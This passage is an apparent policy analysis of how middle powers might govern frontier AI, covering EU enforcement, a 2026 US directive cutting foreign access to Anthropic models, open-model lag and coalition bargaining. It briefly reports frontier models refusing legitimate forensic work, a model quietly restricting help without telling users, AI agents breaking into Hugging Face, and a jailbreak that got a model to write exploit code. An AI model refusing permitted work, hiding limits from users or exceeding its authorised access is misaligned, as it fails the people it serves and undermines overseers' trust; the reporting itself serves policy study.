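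Chatham House describes the network as a loose arrangement that members did not design for political action. The network can spread methods and warnings, but it can't require a company to give access to its models. Access to the newest models remains uneven even among members. By June, the EU said Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the Commission its restricted cyber model, but most other members still had no access.

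Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have some body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Members with expertise but no such authority could therefore work with the EU. Suppose Singapore found that a model helped its testers plan an attack on a power station. Singapore couldn't order a change, but it could send the evidence to the AI Office, which could run its own tests and restrict the model in Europe. Kenya could also send the Office incident reports. The Office may have too few staff to do its job on its own, and it already has a contract with METR on measuring the risk of losing control of a model.

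This arrangement could make developers less willing to cooperate. They may give the British institute access partly because it can't punish them. If its findings led to fines in Brussels, a company might offer less access, or insist on a contract that barred the institute from sharing its results with regulators there. India's government faced a similar problem with incident reports, and proposed a national database that carries no threat of a penalty so that people would be willing to use it. A reasonable compromise might be to give the developer time to repair a weakness and tell Brussels only if it doesn't. But a model that is already dangerous to the public may need a faster response.

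The partner with more resources would also tend to choose the methods and priorities. An institute in Nairobi might spend its time collecting cases for Brussels while the problems Kenyans care about most, such as fraud in Swahili, came last.

### Whether Washington can shield its companies

Leicht calls the code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", but expects developers to turn to the US government for help once a rule becomes very costly. He also doubts that the EU gained much beyond California's Senate Bill 53, which already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

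California's law makes it harder to credit the EU's Act for safety improvements. If OpenAI publishes a better safety framework, it may be responding to California's law instead. The EU's Act still adds powers to inspect a model and restrict its sale, though these add little if the Commission never uses them. It also covers companies that don't operate in California.

The Commission's record so far partly supports Leicht. It has asked about incidents that happened months ago, and President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could worsen those tensions. US pressure succeeded against Canada's digital tax, though the EU's market is much larger.

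Other evidence points the other way. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. The Commission's power to fine providers of those models began in August as planned. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed how it displays search results to stop favouring its other services. American pressure therefore didn't prevent a large fine or a change in the product. But Google can display results differently in Europe at little cost, so the case is better evidence of the EU's willingness to enforce its laws than of the Brussels effect.

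Washington may also object less to testing requirements than to other rules. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. Companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer period. Because the US government wants to test models itself, it would find it hard to call testing unreasonable, although it may still refuse to let foreigners do it. It would be much more likely to retaliate against a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

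The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be the best test of Leicht's view. He is probably wrong about the EU if the Commission orders a costly change and the companies make it worldwide, and probably right if the Commission drops the case after a threat of tariffs. The companies might also satisfy the Commission with better documents, without changing their models or research practices, which would support Christoph's argument about two-tier compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are already urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, so the Commission would face some criticism at home if it retreated.

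Researchers could test the Brussels effect directly by sending the same dangerous requests from accounts in Germany, Kenya and the United States before and after a European demand. If refusals rose from 80% to 95% in all three countries, the developer would have changed its product for everyone. If they rose only in Germany, the developer would be running two versions. Developers update their models for many reasons, so the researchers would also need records showing why the company made the change. This method would miss changes to security and internal testing, which only inspectors or employees could confirm.

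The institutes could provide similar evidence about their own influence. Once a developer has had time to fix a weakness, the institutes could publish what they found, what the developer changed and whether it delayed a release. They could also list the models they asked to test but didn't get. Without that list, a record of successful cooperation could reflect only the developers most willing to cooperate.

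## Whether access to the best models can be relied on

A safer model does little for people abroad if the US government won't let them use it. In June 2026, foreigners lost access to two of Anthropic's models for less than three weeks. Governments have drawn large conclusions from that short outage.

### The June cut-off

In early April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software. Leicht writes that when Anthropic wanted to admit more users, Washington objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. On 2 June the company nevertheless announced about 150 new partners from more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included India, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful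 Mythos AI Model to India*. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access, so some had probably not started when the trouble began on 12 June.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5.21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring every foreign national from both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

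Anthropic's other models stayed available, apparently including Mythos Preview, the version promised to foreign partners in the 2 June announcement. Those partners may therefore have lost only its successor. Later accounts, including Carnegie's, usually treat the two as the same model.

US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the Anthropic models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

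On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| Who | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users everywhere, including Americans | Fable 5 | 19 days |
| US organisations on the approved list | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both versions | 14 days for Mythos 5, 18 for Fable 5 |
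| Glasswing partners abroad | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days |
| The European Union | An offer of access to Mythos | Still negotiating on 1 July |

The practical damage was probably small. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so hardly any hospital or bank could have come to depend on it, and slightly weaker models were still on sale. The same order would do much more harm to a health service that had relied on a model for two years. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it thinks this appropriate, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

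### How allied governments responded

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Carney used the episode to warn against relying on a few powerful American firms, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. French and German intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

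At the G7 summit in France, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that such a scheme would increase other countries' fears of falling behind in cybersecurity. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls and apply similar standards, rather than have controls imposed on them.

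No ally is known to have retaliated. In the last full week of June, while the directive was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, apparently without making access a condition of signing. Allies that controlled a chokepoint got no early relief either, since Lutnick's first approved list contained only American organisations.

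While Brussels negotiated for access to Mythos, it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second supplier helps if Washington is in a dispute with one company, but not if an order covers every American developer.

### From published tiers to a single letter

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. The middle tier of about 120 countries, including India, Kenya, Switzerland and 17 EU members, faced default limits of around 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in the United States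 and allied countries.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not foreigners' use of those models over the internet.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule because it thought the tiers were too complicated and insulted friendly countries. That July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI instead. Under the programme that followed, groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy.

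The June directive fit neither the tier system nor the export programme. The tiers were harsh on Kenya and Poland, but every government could look up its own tier. The directive came without notice and treated Britain and Japan the same as everyone else. Countries in the export programme buy their chips, cloud services and models as one American package, so they have the most to lose from a sudden order.

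The legal basis of the Commerce Department's June directive is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power when it issued the directive. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but a win would protect foreigners only until Congress passed the bill.

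In August five US senators demanded an explanation in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They argued that customers who can't predict when they might lose access to an American model will plan around the uncertainty, and that some will choose Chinese models. Allies have some protection because American companies lose sales when their products look unreliable, but this protects Germany, a large market, much better than Malawi.

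### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors treat the June episode as an early sign of one of four possible futures. The futures differ in whether progress is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium, the lead of the best systems over cheap ones, is large or small.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. This could happen if more compute keeps bringing big improvements and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Developers would also have to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Washington would then have the motive and the ability to ration the best systems. Allied government agencies might get special access, but most other users would not. Carnegie thinks the best option for some middle powers would be a position in the supply chain, or another form of dependence, that made Washington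 reluctant to cut them off.

The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Judging by their names, they fit the remaining combinations as shown in the table. The advice in the last two columns is inferred by applying Carnegie's two variables to South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory, and to Kenya, which has no chokepoint. Only the use of a chokepoint in the first row is Carnegie's own recommendation.

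| Scenario | Progress | Premium | South Korea | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Seek guaranteed access in return for memory chips | Join a larger group that can ask for access, and prepare to work without it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Meet the security conditions for the top tier | Press for published conditions and help in meeting them |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise factories and retrain workers quickly | Build skills and defences before attackers make full use of the same models |
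| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Export machinery that runs on its own open models | Adapt cheap open models for clinics, farms and schools |

The two countries' positions differ most in Chokepoint World. South Korea has something to offer, although its reliance on American troops makes a threat risky. Kenya would depend on others to include it, and a programme like Glasswing might not. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so if developers continue to choose partners by how many people an attack would hurt, they will rarely pick a Kenyan payment system, even if most Kenyans use it every day.

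When the best models are only slightly better than open ones, it matters much less that Kenya controls no chokepoint in the AI supply chain, because a clinic in Nairobi can use the same open models as a Korean factory.

Neither government needs to predict which scenario will arrive, and Carnegie warns that the world may move between them. In all four, it makes sense for Kenya to train engineers, keep backups and avoid contracts that tie a ministry to one supplier. South Korea should do the same and keep investing in memory chips. The hardest decision is probably whether to spend billions on a national frontier model, which would be most valuable in Chokepoint World but might be nearly redundant in Adopt for Advantage.

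### How far open models lag behind

Before Mythos, most estimates put open-weight models only months behind the best models. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag on a particular skill can be longer or shorter.

The 2026 evidence on hacking is mixed. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast includes closed models, so open ones might take longer. Anthropic also had some incentive to make the danger sound close, since it was asking people to take Glasswing seriously.

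But when Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same exploit. So open models can already do some routine security work. This is little evidence of how well they can carry out the long, difficult attacks at which Mythos is much better than its predecessors.

A lag of six months hardly matters for most office work. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks and cost a fraction of what American models do. Suppose a Kenyan ministry uses AI to draft 10,000 letters a month, and the best closed model makes mistakes in 5% of them and an open model in 8%. With the open model, staff would have to correct 300 more letters a month, which is a nuisance, but nobody is trying to exploit the extra mistakes.

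In cyber defence, a defender without the newest model may face an attacker who has it. Suppose a hospital's software contains 40 flaws that the newest model can find, and an open model can find 25 of them. Even if the hospital fixes all 25, an attacker with the newest model can find the other 15 and needs only one. If the open model catches up six months later, the hospital can fix the rest, but the attacker may already have copied its patient records.

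The example assumes that the attacker has a better model than the hospital. Leicht expects attackers to get close to the frontier through stolen models, jailbreaks and the best open systems. If a criminal has only the same open model as the hospital, that model's lag behind Anthropic's gives the criminal no advantage. The lag is most dangerous when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or someone else who can steal, build or jailbreak a top model.

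Access also helps only those who can act on what the model finds. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic now sees checking, reporting and fixing them as the main bottleneck.

Defenders can lose a model's help without any government order. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model, the senators wrote, because American frontier models refused to do much of the forensic work. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 also added a filter that blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. In both cases, a weaker open model on a government's own servers is a useful backup.

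### Telling safety from advantage

A restriction that keeps foreigners from using a model may still be good for the world. If a model could reliably help someone start a pandemic, Kenyans would be safer if very few people anywhere could use it. But a government can also cite safety to give its own companies a head start or to make allies more obedient. Outsiders can't observe officials' motives directly, so they have to judge them by how the restriction works.

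A government can start by checking whether the restricted model adds any danger. Anthropic is working with other companies on a way to score jailbreaks by how much they let users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company was defending its own product, but a foreign testing institute with the details could repeat the experiment on models still on sale. If the results hold up, the ban on Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep that technique from attackers.

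The directive barred British government testers, who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before release, but not unvetted Americans. A government concerned only with safety would normally want those testers to continue. As Chatham House notes, cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a crisis. Nationality has some relevance to the fear of diversion, because American prosecutors can reach people at home more easily. But it is a crude measure of risk, especially for employees of Anthropic or an allied cyber agency.

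The way the episode ended suggests that the motive was safety more than advantage. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Lutnick then withdrew the controls. No public evidence shows that allies had to make trade concessions or weaken their laws in return, although Regnier felt it necessary to tell reporters that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The directive also harmed an American company and its American customers, which a government seeking an advantage would be unlikely to do. However, the order in which users regained access to Mythos 5 favoured Americans.

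A third possible motive was a dispute with Anthropic. The administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and was already in a legal battle with it, and Leicht describes the export controls as a way to settle the dispute. On balance, the record best fits a real security worry that officials acted on hastily, with their bad relationship with Anthropic making matters worse. Allies were mostly bystanders, so good behaviour towards Washington wouldn't have protected them.

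Answers to the senators' questions would help foreign governments judge the next case. The senators asked which standards and legal powers the administration uses, whether independent experts can take part, how a company can appeal, when restrictions end and how allies will keep access. They also asked whether developers with similar capabilities get similar treatment. Britain or Japan could ask for the same answers, in confidence if necessary. Washington might refuse in good faith because some evidence is secret, but it could still show that evidence to an allied security agency.

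The clearest sign that the United States had withdrawn a model to gain an advantage would be an offer to restore it in return for an unrelated concession. If Canada dropped a tax or Kazakhstan left China's AI organisation, for example, the model would be no less dangerous.

Companies can also restrict models for mixed reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 originally limited its help with building frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic and said the limit avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. The limit might slow reckless developers, but it could also hinder a careful Korean or French competitor. Anthropic later apologised and made the limit visible, so a competitor abroad can now at least see when it applies and use another model.

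## Whether middle powers would hold together

American allies mostly looked separately for ways around the June access cut-off. Bargaining over chokepoints or imposing an embargo would require much more unity, because each country would have to turn down offers that excluded the others.

### The temptation of a private deal

The Netherlands and South Korea could jointly tell the United States that they will keep supplying lithography machines and memory chips only if both countries get lasting access to frontier models and prompt reports of serious incidents. The United States could instead offer one of them a private deal, such as lower tariffs or guaranteed access for that country's companies. China could do the same with rare-earth licences.

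The table shows what each country would gain, in billions of dollars a year. The figures are invented, and the Dutch gain comes first in each cell.

| | South Korea insists on common terms | South Korea makes a private deal |
|---|---|---|
| **The Netherlands insists on common terms** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **The Netherlands makes a private deal** | 8, −2 | 2, 2 |

If South Korea insists, the Netherlands gets 8 from a private deal and 6 from insisting too. If South Korea makes a private deal, the Netherlands gets 2 from doing the same and loses 2 from insisting, because it faces American retaliation alone. A private deal is therefore better for the Netherlands whatever South Korea does, and the same is true for South Korea. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country ends up with 2 when both could have had 6 by insisting together.

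The result depends on how much a private deal is worth. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories. Tran argues that the exemptions bought the companies time, but notes that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling it might revoke them. If the Dutch thought there was a 50% chance that Washington would break its promise and leave them with 2, a private deal would be worth only 5 on average. Insisting together would then be better, provided each country trusted the other to do it, so American unreliability makes a coalition easier to hold together.

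Governments sometimes refuse private deals and sometimes seek special treatment. In August, Canada refused a private deal with the United States. According to GZERO Media, American negotiators wanted to restrict Canada's ability to form new trade alliances. The United States imposed a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it. A month later, France pressed the EU to lift sanctions on one Russian oligarch, and Luxembourg demanded the same for another. The EU lifted the sanctions on both men, although many other members were unhappy. If the EU has trouble resisting special requests even with shared laws and courts, a looser group will probably find it harder.

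### What would change the result

Countries that buy AI but make no chips, such as Kenya or Canada, would benefit from common terms without risking any chip exports, so the richer ones could help by paying the countries that take the risk. If each country that insisted on common terms received an extra 3, insisting together would give it 9, more than the 8 it would get by making its own deal while the other insisted. But a country that expected the other to give in would still make its own deal, because insisting alone would give it only 1. The payment would have to exceed 4 to make insisting the better choice in every case, and Washington could respond by raising its offer.

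A penalty of 5 for making a private deal would also make insisting the better choice for each country, whatever the other country did. The coalition might penalise a country by excluding it from joint contracts or data centres, as the contribution rule in the Brookings plan would allow. But if both countries make private deals, nobody is left to impose the penalty.

Members could instead reduce the harm a country suffers when it faces retaliation alone. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* proposes pacts in which members respond together to tariffs against any one of them, somewhat as NATO members promise to defend each other. A conditional promise, like the 20% rule in the plan to stop superintelligence, also protects early signatories. Members could also agree that any better terms one of them gets must extend to all, so Washington could no longer win over one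 country with a concession to that country alone.

Countries can cooperate more easily when they negotiate repeatedly, even without payments or penalties. Suppose the two countries negotiate with Washington every year, and a private deal by either one ends their cooperation for good. The country that defects gains 2 this year and loses 4 in every later year. Let δ be the weight it gives next year compared with this year. Insisting is better for it when 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so δ must be at least one third. Most governments care about next year at least that much. But if Washington offered 20 instead of 8, the gain from defecting would rise to 14, and δ would have to be at least about 0.78.

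Rapid progress in AI could lower δ, the weight a government gives to future benefits, because the government might think that access this year will matter more than anything it could negotiate later. Repeated dealing also sustains cooperation only if countries notice private deals. The Dutch agreement with Washington on lithography exports in January 2023 was not published, so a coalition would probably need its members to disclose such agreements.

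### Two rival clubs

The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models, and the group already includes many of the countries a middle-power coalition would need. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the EU, which joined in late June after France dropped its opposition. The declaration is non-binding, but members get access to shared investment projects, according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

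In July, 29 countries signed on as founding members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists 12 countries from Asia and 10 from Africa, along with three from Latin America (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three from Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). The Asian members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) says the organization's aims include joint research and reducing inequalities.

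Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan have about 750 million people between them, and a coalition against superintelligence would probably need such countries if India stayed out. Joining China's organisation doesn't prevent them from joining another group, but it gives Beijing a chance to make its offer first. But Beijing may not be a more reliable supplier than Washington. CNA reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, even as President Xi promotes open-weight technology.

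The State Department's draft letter, reported in August, would add a penalty by requiring Pax Silica members to stay out of competing initiatives. It includes the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Because the letter doesn't name China, Brookings thinks the wording could also cover projects that middle powers set up themselves, which might include the institution proposed in the Call for Control. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a response in Chinese state media, quotes observers who call the letter a zero-sum manoeuvre that is bound to fail, though China has an obvious interest in that prediction.

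Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and China's organisation three weeks later, then signed the Call for Control in September. Its government said it hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Joining all three was sensible while none of them required much in return. Tran describes such hedging as insurance against committing too early to the wrong side. But because countries hedge, a large membership is weak evidence of how many would stay once membership required more of them.

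Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, suggests that middle powers use their place in Pax Silica to ask for common testing standards and incident reporting as conditions for joint projects. This would be less confrontational than forming a rival club, and the countries with chokepoints already take part in Pax Silica. But middle powers would still have to refuse separate deals, and Washington would be running the meetings.

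### What divides these states

Security is probably what divides middle powers most. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that officials in Tokyo think only America can deter China, while a senior European thinks Canada, which has plenty of energy and no hostile army nearby, can confront Washington in ways Europeans cannot. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that Britain's offer in April to share its AI testing experience with other middle powers came with an assurance that this would not weaken its relationship with the United States.

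Depending on the United States for security doesn't always stop countries from resisting it. When President Trump threatened Greenland, European leaders supported Denmark and prepared trade measures, and he settled for a security pact after financial markets fell. But solidarity is much easier when a European country's territory is threatened than in a dispute over who can use an AI model.

Regime type matters more for some kinds of AI policy than others. Norway and Bahrain can agree to report an AI agent that hacks into a hospital, but would find it harder to agree on facial recognition or whistleblower protection. Democracies may also find it harder to keep private deals secret. The public could read Australia's emails about the Medicare breach because a minister had to table them in parliament, while the United Arab Emirates might not publish anything similar.

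Rich and poor countries also want different things. Norway may care most about preventing a catastrophe, while Kenya may first want computing power and models that work well in Swahili. The offer of a $500 million data centre would hardly affect Germany's foreign policy, but Kenya might find it difficult to refuse. Some large developing countries also dislike being organised by rich ones. Hindustan Times says that Brazil, South Africa and India are not sure Canada has a mandate to lead them.

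Finally, countries that supply chips have different interests from countries that only buy AI. South Korea's SK Hynix earns more when American companies build more data centres, so a slowdown in frontier development would cost the country exports and tax revenue. Kenya would lose neither and could easily support a slowdown, but South Korea would find it hard to use its leverage to get one unless other countries shared its losses.

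### A treaty without the great powers

The landmine convention shows that middle powers can make a serious treaty without the great powers. UN negotiations that required consensus had produced only weak limits on mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Campaign groups and governments such as Norway's helped draft it, and 122 states signed in December 1997. During the negotiations the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, and it stayed out after the other governments refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

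More than 160 countries eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they destroyed over 50 million stored mines. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The United States also largely stopped using landmines, though it never joined the treaty and supplied some mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Middle powers could organise AI agreements the way Canada organised the treaty banning landmines. A group of willing governments can set a deadline, work with outside experts and avoid any forum where one country has a veto. The treaty's benefits didn't depend on every country joining, because a country that cleared its own fields was safer even if the United States kept its mines. Incident reporting and screening of DNA orders have some of the same advantage.

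A ban on superintelligence would be very different from the landmine convention. Many of the convention's members had mines to destroy, whereas middle powers have almost no frontier models to give up. Mines were also a cheap weapon that most armies could replace, while the United States and China consider AI central to their military and economic power.

Even the landmine ban weakened when members felt less safe. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in late 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control later in 2026. Their withdrawal from the landmine ban suggests that they would reconsider a binding AI agreement if it seemed to endanger their defence, even if they signed the Call sincerely.

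### A treaty with trade measures and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries later tightened these limits into a near-complete phase-out. Every UN member has joined, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to recover by around 2066.

Two features of the treaty made staying out costly. Members agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. In 1990 they also created a fund to help developing countries switch to alternatives. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

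The trade ban worked like the penalty in the Dutch and Korean example, and the fund worked like the side payment. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply. Under an AI agreement, members could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips with countries that refused inspections, and richer members could pay for computing power, testing and trained staff in countries that accepted inspections.

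The treaty also could not take effect until at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined. An equivalent test for AI would count computing power. The United States hosts about 72% of that power, so no coalition could reach two-thirds without it. Most of the treaty's trade measures would also be weak at first if the largest owner of chips stayed out.

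The United States was one of the main supporters of the Montreal Protocol. American officials calculated that preventing skin cancer at home would be worth far more than the treaty's cost, and chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a frontier model. Tran adds that AI changes faster and is harder to observe than the subjects of earlier agreements like this one. As with CFCs, though, a fairly small number of companies make most of the important products, and poorer countries may need help to join an agreement.

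### Rachman's doubts and the case for narrow aims

Gideon Rachman's column of 24 November followed a meeting in Shenzhen between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. He found it sinister that the three had met alone, even though they agreed on nothing important. In the version published by Búsqueda, he points out that Europeans wanted a say in talks on Ukraine but proposed a negotiating team of five countries and two EU institutions. Outside Europe, nobody can speak for middle powers as a group. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, the presidents of Brazil and Argentina are ideological opposites, and India would object to being called a middle power.

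The gap in company valuations is just as discouraging. Rachman reports that investors valued France's Mistral at about $24 billion, while Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, more than 60 times as much. A country offered access by Anthropic may therefore have little reason to risk losing it for a coalition whose developers are so much smaller.

The trend in military AI supports his doubts. The Netherlands and South Korea have led summits on the subject, where governments sign voluntary declarations. Ariga notes that more than 60 states endorsed the declarations in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 of the 85 at the 2026 summit did. She thinks many states feared restraining themselves while competitors didn't, and some were unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop.

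The best reply comes from Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who told GZERO Media that middle powers are more likely to succeed when they choose a narrow issue and avoid confronting the United States or China directly. ASEAN, for example, has nearly eliminated tariffs among its members, and in July ten European countries started a joint project on ballistic missile defence. Rachman himself credits European governments with replacing American funding for Ukraine. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, also cites Carney's advice to form coalitions issue by issue.

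Narrow aims succeed more often partly because they require fewer concessions. Low tariffs within ASEAN don't require Washington to give anything up, whereas a limit on training frontier models would. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media that middle powers would have to persuade the United States or China to change their minds on AI, and lack the power to force them. Ashford's argument is therefore encouraging for shared testing and incident reporting, but much less so for the plan to stop superintelligence.

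### Which joint actions need the most unity

The table ranks possible actions by how much unity they need, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could change places.

| Joint action | Who has to take part | What happens if one country leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports and test methods | Any two countries | The others lose its information but can continue |
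| Buy AI for public services only if it passes agreed tests | Several large buyers | Developers have slightly less reason to run the tests |
| Build a model or data centre together | The countries paying for it | The others have to replace its money and skills |
| Require the same tests before a model goes on sale | The EU and a few other large markets | Developers may release models there first |
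| Refuse private deals on access | Most countries with chokepoints | Washington can put more pressure on the rest |
| Withhold chipmaking supplies | The supplier and countries willing to share its losses | The supplier gives in, or bears the losses alone |
| Embargo a superpower for years | Most large economies outside the superpowers | Banned trade can pass through the country that left |

Sharing reports needs little unity because no country gains much by leaving. A country that stops sending reports may stop receiving them, so the others don't need to arrange a separate penalty. An embargo needs much more unity because each country that leaves recovers its own trade while the others continue to lose theirs. Unfortunately, the actions that would put the most pressure on developers are mostly near the bottom of the table, among those that need the most unity.

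Governments could start with the least demanding kinds of cooperation and see who keeps their commitments. If South Korea and the Netherlands reliably exchanged incident reports for three years, they would have some reason to trust each other on access deals. But a country that kept its commitments when little was at stake might still break them for an offer worth billions of dollars.

If Washington sent the draft letter, Kazakhstan could leave China's organisation, leave Pax Silica, or keep both memberships and see whether the United States expelled it. Its choice would show how well these penalties work on a country with valuable minerals. A better test of the middle powers' unity would be whether any other Pax Silica member objected to an expulsion.

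Another access cut-off would provide even better evidence if Washington then offered to restore a model for only one ally. If Japan, for example, got the first offer and accepted at once, that would support Rachman's view. If it refused until South Korea and Germany received the same terms, coalitions over access would look much more realistic. Researchers would need to see the offers, since a country that never received one hasn't shown that it would refuse.

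A serious AI accident might change every government's incentives to cooperate. In March, Chatham House (2026) described international coordination as "close to impossible" under present conditions and urged governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might create an opening for it. Frightened governments could come to value joint action more than any private deal. They could also each rush to ask Washington for help first, much as rich countries signed their own vaccine contracts in 2020. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing before a crisis how to share warnings, testers and emergency access, while none of them knows which country will need help.
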